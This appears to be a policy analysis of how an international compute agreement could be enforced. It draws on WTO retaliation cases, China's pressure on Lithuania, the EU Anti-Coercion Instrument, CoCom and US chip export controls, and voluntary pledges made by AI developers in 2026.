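If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) loses a case and does not comply, the WTO can authorise the state that brought the case to withdraw trade benefits, up to the value of its own losses. Other members may not join in. This remedy was enough for the EU in the steel dispute, because American exporters needed the European market.

Retaliation was of little use to Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people. In 2003 Antigua complained that American law shut out its online gambling companies, and it won on the main point. In December 2007 arbitrators put its losses at $21 million a year. Antigua had claimed $3.4 billion, and the United States had suggested $500,000. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have raised prices in Antigua, so the arbitrators let it suspend protection for American copyrights, patents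 and trademarks instead.

WTO members gave the final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua discussed setting up a website to sell American films and software but never used the authorisation. It was still asking for a settlement more than a decade after the award. The United States had meanwhile agreed on compensation with the EU, Japan and Canada for closing its gambling market.

Suspending intellectual property rights could work better in a compute agreement. A country that makes no chips could stop protecting the patents and copyrights of the defector's AI companies, and its own firms would gain from using them. But this would hurt only companies that earn money from those rights in that country.

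In 2002 Mexico proposed that a state unable to use its right to retaliate should be able to transfer it. Antigua could then have sold its right to Brazil, for example, and Brazil would have raised tariffs on American goods. WTO members never adopted the idea. The economists Kyle Bagwell, Petros Mavroidis and Robert Staiger analysed auctions of such rights and found that sometimes nobody would bid, even though several countries would gain from retaliating. This is second-order free-riding again, since each country might also benefit if another bought the right. The problem disappears if the offending state can bid to cancel the right. The United States could then have paid Antigua and kept its law.

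Economic coercion is even harder to bring before the WTO. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt new trade tool to defend EU from economic blackmail*, a state can use the dispute procedure only if the coercion also breaks a trade rule.

### China's pressure on Lithuania

In November 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name instead of "Chinese Taipei". China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, blocked most imports from Lithuania. It also held back goods that Lithuanian companies had already paid for and pressed multinationals to drop Lithuanian suppliers.

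Direct exports to China made up only 0.7% of Lithuania's total exports, according to *Memo on an 'Economic Article 5' to counter authoritarian coercion* (Rasmussen and Daalder, 2022). The share rises to 3.2% when Lithuanian components in other countries' products are included. Goods from China made up 3.7% of Lithuania's imports, and Lithuanian factories needed some of them to make exports for other markets. Estimates of the fall in direct exports to China range from 80% (Council on Foreign Relations) to 91%, probably because they cover different periods.

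The pressure on multinationals divided Lithuania from its partners. The German-Baltic Chamber of Commerce warned the Lithuanian government that German-owned factories might have to close unless it repaired relations with Beijing. Lithuania kept the office's name, although President Gitanas Nausėda said in January 2022 that choosing it had been a mistake.

Other EU members kept trading with China, and none retaliated against it. Lithuania instead received loans and statements of support. The EU opened a WTO case in January 2022 with the support of the G7 group of large democracies, but later suspended it. The United States signed a $600 million export credit agreement, and Taiwan set up a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme. The European Commission approved €130 million in aid for affected companies under a Lithuanian scheme, which mainly meant allowing Lithuania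 to spend its own money.

### Promises to retaliate together

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, proposed an "economic Article 5", named after NATO's mutual defence clause. A democracy under economic pressure from an autocracy could ask other democracies for help. They would condemn the pressure and, if it continued, impose countermeasures together. They would also offer the victim credit and alternative markets.

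The proposal is less binding than its name suggests. Rasmussen and Daalder would leave the response to consultation among all members, and suggest that the text might have to set out political principles instead of fixed rules. This makes it similar to the invented clause that only required members to meet. The flexibility is well founded, because coercion is easy to disguise. After European leaders met the Dalai Lama in 2008, for example, China cited "quality and safety problems" with food from the EU.

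The countermeasures must also be proportionate to the coercion, which would have made them very small in Lithuania's case. Lithuania exported goods worth about €35 billion in 2021, so its direct exports to China came to roughly

€35 billion × 0.007 ≈ €245 million.

A penalty on the same amount of trade would have affected about 0.05% of China's exports to the EU that year. Including components sold through other countries would raise the share to about 0.25%. China could easily accept such a loss if its treatment of Lithuania discouraged other governments from helping Taiwan.

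The political scientist Victor Cha wants a more definite threat. In *Collective Resilience* (2023) and in testimony to the US Congress the same year, he proposes that states China has targeted promise to retaliate together if China acts against any one of them. They would withhold goods that China buys mostly from them. Japan, for instance, supplies over 90% of the silver powder that China imports for solar panels.

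Cha (2023), in *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, counts eighteen countries that China had targeted since 2008. In 2022, China depended on these countries for more than 70% of its imports of 412 kinds of goods, and they sold China $46.7 billion of these goods. For 169 of the goods, with sales of $12.8 billion, the share was more than 90%.

The first total is less than 2% of China's imports that year. A cheap component can still be hard to replace, but the list also includes whisky, brandy and grass seed for football pitches. The figures measure only shares of imports, and Cha acknowledges that China may be able to make some of the goods itself. China publishes no production data for individual products (Leshner 2026), so its reliance on imports is hard to measure.

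Cha expects some states to free-ride and small states to fear that China will target them first. The testimony therefore suggests starting with the G7 and Australia, which are harder for China to coerce individually. The table shows each country's 2022 exports to China of goods that met the 70% threshold.

| Country | Kinds of goods | Value ($ billion) | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 11.5 | 31% |
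| Australia | 14 | 10.6 | 28% |
| Canada | 18 | 5.1 | 14% |
| Japan | 124 | 5.0 | 13% |
| France | 27 | 2.5 | 7% |
| Italy | 55 | 1.2 | 3% |
| Germany | 64 | 0.8 | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 0.5 | 1% |

The United States and Australia would supply nearly 60% of the threatened trade and would lose those sales if members carried out the threat. Germany would give up very little under this plan, although China could still retaliate against Germany's much larger exports of other goods.

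Cha hopes that members would never have to retaliate. Drezner, another political scientist, replies that Beijing would probably test the coalition at least once, and he is wary of any plan that depends on "political will". To address the cost, Cha proposes a compensation fund and alternative markets for members that lose trade. Members would do best to pay into such a fund in advance, as in the earlier example.

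Governments have so far agreed to much less. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders announced closer coordination against economic coercion (*The United States Seeks to Counter China's "Economic Coercion"*, 2023) but did not promise to retaliate on one another's behalf. Christie and Wigell conclude that Western allies have no actual economic security alliance.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

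The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) sets out a procedure of several steps for responding to economic coercion, instead of promising to retaliate. It defines coercion as a non-EU country using, or threatening to use, trade or investment measures to interfere in the "legitimate sovereign choices" of the EU or a member state.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | Commission | Normally 4 months |
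| Find that it is coercion | Council, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally 10 at most |
| Seek an end to it through talks, and assess whether to respond | Commission | Normally 6 months at most |
| Adopt countermeasures | Commission, with a committee of member governments | None |
| Apply them | Commission | Normally within 3 months of adoption |

If each step with a time limit takes the maximum normally allowed, countermeasures start after about 15 months. The Commission can move faster, and in urgent cases it can apply countermeasures without first warning the other country. But a compute coalition that needed even three months to protect a member would leave that member without help throughout the 12-day training run in the earlier example.

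The countermeasures can include tariffs, export bans, exclusion from public contracts, limits on investment and banking, and the suspension of intellectual property rights. Under the regulation, the Commission "shall" adopt them once certain conditions are met. One condition is that they serve the EU's interest, which the Commission judges by weighing the harm to European companies and consumers against the value of resisting pressure. The Commission can therefore decline to act without breaking the rule.

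Member governments also have two chances to stop the process. A finding of coercion needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A committee of national officials then votes on the countermeasures. If the committee is deadlocked, the Commission cannot adopt them, but it can amend the plan or take it to an appeal committee. The EU's general rules allow the Commission to proceed if the appeal committee is also deadlocked. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument* points out that this is still easier than imposing EU sanctions, which require unanimity.

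The first vote matters most for exposed members. *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, collected 27 public cases of coercion against EU members since 2016. The members that were directly targeted or especially exposed never formed the required majority by themselves. The broadest case involved seven members, and twelve of the EU's 27 members appear in no case. A targeted country would always have had to persuade governments with less at stake. The Council never voted, so this doesn't prove that those governments would have refused to help.

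### Threats from Washington and Beijing

Governments considered using the EU's anti-coercion instrument in the spring of 2025, when President Trump announced new tariffs, but did not do so. Some members of the European Parliament and analysts warned that a threat the EU never carried out would not deter anyone, according to TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la "bazuca" de la UE*.

A clearer case came in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with an extra 10% tariff from 1 February, rising to 25% in June. The tariff would remain until they reached a deal on the sale of Greenland, a Danish territory. The regulation covers threats as well as measures already in force, and Trump made his demand publicly. French President Emmanuel Macron planned to ask the EU to activate the instrument, according to Antena 3's *Macron vrea "activarea instrumentului anti-coerciție"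 al UE împotriva SUA*.

Six of the eight countries were EU members. They had about 43% of the EU's population and would have needed the support of at least nine more members to secure a finding. The European Parliament also called for the instrument's use, but the EU held back while it negotiated, and Trump later softened his threats, according to Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian report based on Politico. The possibility of retaliation, the talks, or both may have contributed to that change.

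The instrument also went unused when China imposed export controls on rare earths in 2025. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Beijing hold'em* attributes the pause China announced that October to American counter-escalation, not to any European action. In January 2026, China banned exports of many minerals and materials to Japan after the Japanese prime minister's comments on Taiwan. Japan supplies more of the goods on Cha's list than any other country in the table, but without a coalition threatening to withhold them, this apparently did not deter Beijing.

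In October 2026, France and Germany asked for a faster EU trade tool, under which the Commission's proposed countermeasures would take effect unless a qualified majority of member states objected, according to The Straits Times' *France, Germany push for EU rapid-response trade tool* (2026). Global Times' *EU reportedly nears new trade tool to restrict market access* reports that the Commission plans to present its proposal on 9 December under the provisional name "ReadyEU". China has already threatened to retaliate, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026).

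The French and German plan reverses the vote on the penalty. GTPO would let the Commission make the finding of coercion but leave governments more control over countermeasures, since a finding alone does not harm the other country. Exposed members would probably accept GTPO's plan more easily, because the French and German plan could let them be outvoted on measures that hurt them, but GTPO's plan would not make retaliation much more certain. The EU's deficit rules also suggest that the Commission might avoid proposing a penalty that large members disliked. *Europe needs new trade tools* (Zurstrassen and Schaupp, 2026) argues that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion and that the real constraint is political.

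### Who provokes and who pays

A promise of joint retaliation may encourage small members to take risks at others' expense. Lithuania alone chose the office's name, and German companies could reasonably ask why they should lose sales over it. The EU regulation partly guards against this by requiring officials to consider whether the foreign country is acting on an internationally recognised legitimate concern. A small member also has some reason to be careful, because it suffers the first losses while it waits for help.

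This danger is much smaller in a compute agreement. If the Dutch government stops ASML's exports because the agreement requires it, the defector would be retaliating against a decision that all members made. The other members would have a stronger obligation to share the cost than they had towards Lithuania, and the defector's motive would be easier to establish.

Members might still prefer to profit when one of them is coerced. Rasmussen and Daalder admit that democracies compete with each other and can gain by taking over an injured country's trade. If a defector banned Dutch cheese and flowers, farmers in other member countries would be glad to supply them instead. A rule against profiteering, like the one the League of Nations committee adopted in 1935, would need someone to enforce it.

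Some critics would rather make coercion less effective than retaliate against it. The Republic of Agora (2023) argues that an American threat to escalate would soon lose credibility and that the small countries China targets would suffer most from any escalation. It recommends resilience and relief for those countries instead. Katada (2026) also prefers diversified trade to collective countermeasures. Australia's experience partly supports them. After China stopped buying Australian coal in 2020, exporters increased their total coal sales by finding buyers in India, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, but wine exports did not fully recover. Cha accepts that diversification is necessary, but objects that it does nothing to stop China from trying again.

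Relief for targeted members is useful whether or not the others retaliate. Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, recommends financial compensation for the companies and member states that a trade conflict hits hardest, and the Commission is preparing a solidarity mechanism, due in December. Activating the EU instrument could hurt some members more than others, according to Horn in *Antitvångsinstrumentet*, so compensation would also make retaliation more credible.

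Joint retaliation is least convincing when the United States is the source of the pressure. Rasmussen and Daalder's plan covers only coercion by autocracies, so Denmark could not have invoked it over Greenland. In Cha's plan, the United States supplies the largest share of the goods that members would threaten to withhold. The EU instrument applies to any non-member, and German officials say the proposed new tool would too, according to iDNES.cz's *Francie a Německo zaslaly Komisi dopis. Chtějí přitvrdit proti obchodnímu nátlaku*. But many European governments rely on American troops and weapons, much as Austria relied on Italy in 1935, and a compensation fund cannot replace that military support.

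Wolf's simulations suggest that European countermeasures can deter countries such as China if they target those countries' economic weaknesses, ideally in coordination with close trading partners. A coalition of middle powers facing Washington would lack the most important of those partners, the United States. It could threaten to withhold Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips, which the American AI industry depends on, but only if the Netherlands and South Korea trusted the other members to support them through American retaliation.

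## Controls on advanced chips and who pays for them

The United States and several allies already block sales to China of their most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls are the closest existing practice to joint enforcement over compute. Each government makes companies apply for a licence before they sell listed goods abroad and refuses some of the applications. China never promised to limit its compute, so the controls do not punish a breach. They do show how far supplier countries will go in jointly giving up sales, which a compute agreement would also require.

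### CoCom and the Toshiba case

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, limited Western exports to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. It met in Paris and eventually had seventeen members: Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They never signed a treaty, but they agreed unanimously on lists of arms, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses. A company that wanted to sell one of the more sensitive items needed an exception, which any other member country could block. Unanimity therefore favoured the embargo, whereas in the MIRI draft's Executive Council a single objection can stop an inspection.

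Each government enforced the lists under its own law, and CoCom had no penalty for a member that didn't. When Britain announced in 1957 that it would stop applying stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union, it faced no sanction, and most other members soon did the same. Congress had tried to create a penalty with the Battle Act of 1951, under which countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid. But the president could make exceptions for most goods, and presidents did so rather than end aid to an ally.

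Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, committed the best-known breach. Between 1982 and 1984 it shipped eight computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which could use them to cut quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had described simpler equipment in its licence applications. An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale wrote to CoCom in December 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. They reopened the case only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with its own evidence.

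A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $16,000) and gave two employees suspended prison sentences. The Japanese government also barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The US Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba products, but American companies that relied on Toshiba's parts lobbied against the ban. The law that Congress passed in 1988 kept Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm out of the American market for three years. It barred their parent companies only from federal contracts, with exemptions.

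The heaviest penalty thus came from one member acting under its own law, years after the sale, and that member softened it because it was itself exposed to the effects. The penalty still led Japan to raise its maximum penalties and hire more export inspectors. But Norwegian police reported that Kongsberg had also supplied controllers for machines from other Western European companies, which Congress did not penalize.

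### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has 42 members, including Russia but not China or Taiwan. Its members still agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides for itself which licences to grant. If Germany refuses a sale and Italy approves essentially the same one within three years, Italy only has to notify the other members, normally within 60 days.

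The Wassenaar Arrangement has never targeted a particular country, and Russia can block any new entry on its control lists. Governments that want to control newer chip-making tools have therefore added them to their national lists in parallel. In September 2024 the United States began to waive licences for some of these goods when they go to countries with equivalent controls, which gives other governments a reason to adopt such controls but does not oblige them to.

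### American rules and the allies that followed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, introduced the main controls on China on 7 October 2022 without waiting for allies to agree. BIS later explained that it wanted to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within the limits, so BIS tightened the limits a year later.

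American toolmakers lost sales immediately, while their Japanese and Dutch competitors could still ship. In January 2023 the three governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan's controls on 23 kinds of chip-making equipment took effect on 23 July, 289 days after the American rules. Dutch controls on ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines, a generation older than its extreme-ultraviolet ones, took effect on 1 September, 329 days after the American rules. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. ASML attributed much of the increase to finally filling old orders, but the delay also gave Chinese factories time to stock up.

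The controls also left a gap in servicing. From October 2022, American citizens needed a licence to support advanced chip factories in China, and American toolmakers withdrew their engineers within days. Dutch and Japanese engineers, however, could mostly keep maintaining machines their companies had already sold. Losing those engineers might hurt a defector with well-equipped factories more than losing its next delivery of machines.

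The United States has also claimed authority over its allies' goods. Under its foreign direct product rule, a product made abroad with American technology or software can need an American licence. In 2020 the rule made TSMC stop taking orders from Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the rule to more chip-making equipment. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

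This exemption works like the penalty for staying out in the earlier numerical example. A government keeps the power to decide on its own companies' licences if it adopts controls that the US government considers suitable. If it refuses, the US government may make those decisions instead.

### China's countermeasures

China has often retaliated within days, and sometimes against the allies too. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium to any country would need a licence. Manufacturers use both metals in semiconductors and defence electronics. In December 2024, the day after BIS announced its wider product rule, China banned exports of the two metals to the United States.

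Rare earths gave China a stronger threat. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, it began to require licences to export seven rare earths. In October it added more and claimed authority over foreign products that contained even small amounts of Chinese material, in effect copying the foreign direct product rule.

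The Dutch experience with Nexperia shows how an ally can suffer from a dispute it doesn't control. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars in Europe and belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company that Washington had blacklisted. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed ones, and so to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block the company's decisions, citing fears that its technology would leave Europe. Court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

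On 4 October, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Honda cut production in North America and German carmakers warned of stoppages, but nobody compensated the carmakers. Trump and Xi then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, China allowed some shipments to resume, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

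Under the same truce, which took effect in November 2025, China paused its October rare-earth controls and its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States, but kept the licences it had introduced in April 2025. When the pauses ran out a year later, China renewed them only briefly. It extended the rare-earth pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the pause on the metals ban to 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says the second date roughly matches the end of the tariff truce. China can therefore threaten to reimpose the restrictions at each round of talks.

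The truce has no agreed way to determine whether either side has breached it. Before the November extension, Bessent urged China to implement its Busan commitments in full, and China protested new American sanctions on two Chinese companies. A former American official told The National that some people in Washington believed China had promised too much and delivered too little.

### What each state can withhold and lose

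The table shows the exposure of the main suppliers, of China, and of a country that hosts data centres with Chinese customers. The target is China, except in China's row, where it is the United States.

| State | What it can withhold | What it earns from the target | What others can withhold from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI chip designs, chip-making tools, cloud access | Nvidia's China sales: $17 billion in the year to January 2025, less since | Rare earths, gallium, germanium; orders for soybeans and aircraft |
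| China | Rare earths, other minerals, its own market | Exports of about $420 billion in 2025 | Advanced chips, tools, spare parts |
| Taiwan | Production of about 90% of the most advanced chips | About 9% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 | Trade with China; secure sea routes |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | About a third of ASML's machine sales in 2025; ASML expected about a fifth in 2026 | Rare earths; chips that Nexperia packages in China |
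| Japan | Chip-making tools and chemicals | About 40% of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025 | Rare earths and other minerals |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Exports of about $131 billion in 2025, with chips the largest item | Minerals; output from Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China |
| Gulf or South-East Asian host | Data-centre capacity | Rent from Chinese customers, with no reliable public total | American chips; Chinese customers and investment |

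The national totals for South Korea and China overstate what a narrow ban on chip exports would cost, because a member that imposed one would not lose all its trade with China unless China retaliated very broadly. The company figures are closer to the direct loss.

Even so, the Netherlands has several times as much at stake as the United States, relative to the size of its economy. ASML's sales of machines to China in 2025 came to roughly €8 billion, or 0.7% of Dutch GDP, while Nvidia's sales there were $17 billion, or about 0.06% of American GDP. These percentages are only a rough guide to the burden, because sales aren't the same as national income and German suppliers make some of the most expensive parts of ASML's machines.

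China would also lose little money by carrying out its main threat, which is to stop exporting rare earths. Those exports, excluding finished magnets, were worth only about half a billion dollars in 2024, less than a tenth of what ASML would lose by leaving the Chinese market. A compute coalition that judged its strength by its chip sales would miss this. The coalition would need stocks of rare earths, or refineries outside China, before it tried to enforce anything.

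China remains short of compute. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributed the gap partly to Huawei making far fewer chips than Nvidia. The controls presumably contributed, but the comparison covers only two sites and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

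### The November 2026 rule

Those rented chips had become the largest gap in the controls. In October 2023 BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but the rule did not expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says demand then moved to neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers. One of these companies, Megaspeed of Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

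BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can fall under the rule if the data centre later takes on such customers. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence.

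The threshold is a speed. BIS measures it in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit of 12 million equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, that many chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

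10²⁴ ÷ (0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 750) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 31 days. A Chinese developer could therefore stay within the American threshold and still complete a run that the MIRI draft would ban.

BIS adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the controls by splitting one network into small sites. A customer might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, though it would find it hard to train one model across them. The controls also exempt chips that run only commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays. To enforce this exemption, regulators have to know what the chips are computing as well as how many there are.

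Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the likely result as a two-tier market, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google get chips more easily than local operators. The United States has thus exempted its own companies from the licence requirement, while the host countries bear the burden. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects delays of months for new projects with Chinese links.

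Operators also dispute whether they were breaking the rules before. BIS now says its 2023 rule already covered renting, although the industry mostly assumed otherwise for three years. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such statements about past deployments contestable. A state that reads its own rules this way can act against conduct that nobody had clearly forbidden. A trigger agreed in advance should remove this risk, among others.

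### The San Francisco Declaration

On the day BIS issued its press release, the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All belong to Pax Silica, an initiative the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Seven countries signed Pax Silica's original declaration at the launch, and 25 parties had signed it by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank.

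The signers of the San Francisco Declaration agree to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, such as ports and communications networks. Tseng reports in The Epoch Times that the declaration also calls for coordinated efforts against economic coercion and for cooperation in enforcing each signer's own rules. Five working groups are to carry it out. None of the commitments Tseng describes sets a compute limit, names a body to detect breaches or sets a penalty for them. Of the four invented clauses, the declaration comes closest to the duty to meet.

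Helping to enforce one another's rules could still be demanding. Singapore signed a text that encourages it to help enforce American controls, and BIS announced a rule imposing new controls on Singapore the same day. The rule also affects the United Arab Emirates, which now needs licences for most advanced chips, and Israel, whose chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's two forms of approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). At least three of the nine partners thus face unilateral controls despite having signed.

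American cooperation has been uneven too. According to The Straits Times, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiry into suspected false declarations about servers, despite repeated requests.

Two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands and Taiwan, did not sign the San Francisco text. The Netherlands was already part of Pax Silica by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and the EU joined that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security* reports that American officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the Commission to sign the San Francisco text a week later, but whether any of them had done so by early December is unclear.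 Taiwan has only guest status in Pax Silica, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. American product rules still apply to both ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

The declaration does not name China. But a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman criticised "exclusive groupings" the next day, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

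### Whether the largest supplier needs a promise

The United States has often got other countries to join its controls without any binding promise. TSMC gave up Huawei as a customer, and Japan and the Netherlands wrote their own rules. Days before the remote-access rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Host countries face a stark choice because they can't replace American chips. Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, summed up Washington's message in Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*: countries that want high-end American chips cannot have Chinese customers. BIS has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

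This power has failed when governments had enough at stake to resist. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies against the order, and France instructed a subsidiary of an American firm to ship its compressors. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 after protests from industry and allies.

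China can also make compliance legally risky. It warned in May 2025 that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei chips could be violating its law against foreign sanctions. Okun and Viterale point out that a business with customers in both countries could then have to break one side's rules to obey the other's. A data-centre operator in Malaysia will probably still choose the American side, since it has no business without the chips. A South Korean memory maker with large factories in China has a much harder choice.

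The larger problem is that Washington has been willing to loosen its controls after imposing them. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made to fit the earlier limits, and within months it let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he told an interviewer in November 2026 that sales of Blackwell chips, a newer generation, might follow in two or three years. An analyst quoted by CNA said the remote-access rule itself could be used as leverage in Trump's talks with Xi.

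Selling older chips to China is defensible because it earns money and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. So far, the policy does not seem to be achieving the second aim. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind (The Straits Times).

The Dutch government bars ASML from selling its more advanced machines to China and receives nothing in return, while the United States takes a share of Nvidia's sales there. The United States also reversed its chip policy more than once in 2025. If it can reopen the Chinese market whenever it wants a trade deal, allies such as the Netherlands have less reason to accept its next request for controls, and China has an incentive to wait for the existing ones to end.

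The United States would therefore gain something by binding itself, but it would have to give up the freedom to trade controls for soybeans, minerals or tariff cuts. Congress could limit that freedom by law, and according to Okun and Viterale four bills on chip security are awaiting a vote. A compute agreement could go further by adapting CoCom's rule on exceptions, so that no supplier could resume sales to the defector until the others agreed. Under such a rule, the Netherlands could have blocked the H200 sales or asked for its own licences in return. The rule would not guarantee a firm embargo, because CoCom's members granted exceptions freely, and in the 1970s the United States asked for more of them than any other member. But it would stop the largest supplier from trading away, on its own, controls that the others had also made sacrifices to maintain.

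## Agreements among AI developers

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so they could in principle limit compute among themselves without a treaty. Their leaders made or signed several public pledges in the autumn of 2026, but none of the pledges includes a penalty for breaking it, partly because competitors that agree to punish one of their group may be violating competition law.

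### The pledges of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to one step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Joint limits on progress would come later and "require government support". According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, these limits could cover training compute. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

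Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The implied penalty for a defector is that Anthropic would return to full speed. Farrell and Maskin's objection to threats of ending cooperation applies here too, because carrying out this penalty would revive the race Anthropic wanted to stop.

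On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. It describes four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signers only "believe" each company "should" adopt these controls, and use "will" only to promise regular meetings. The accord also contains a firmer line, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces.

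The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two signers could do different things and both claim to comply. Trump called it "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. A consumer regulator might still act against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but the other signers have not promised to take any action.

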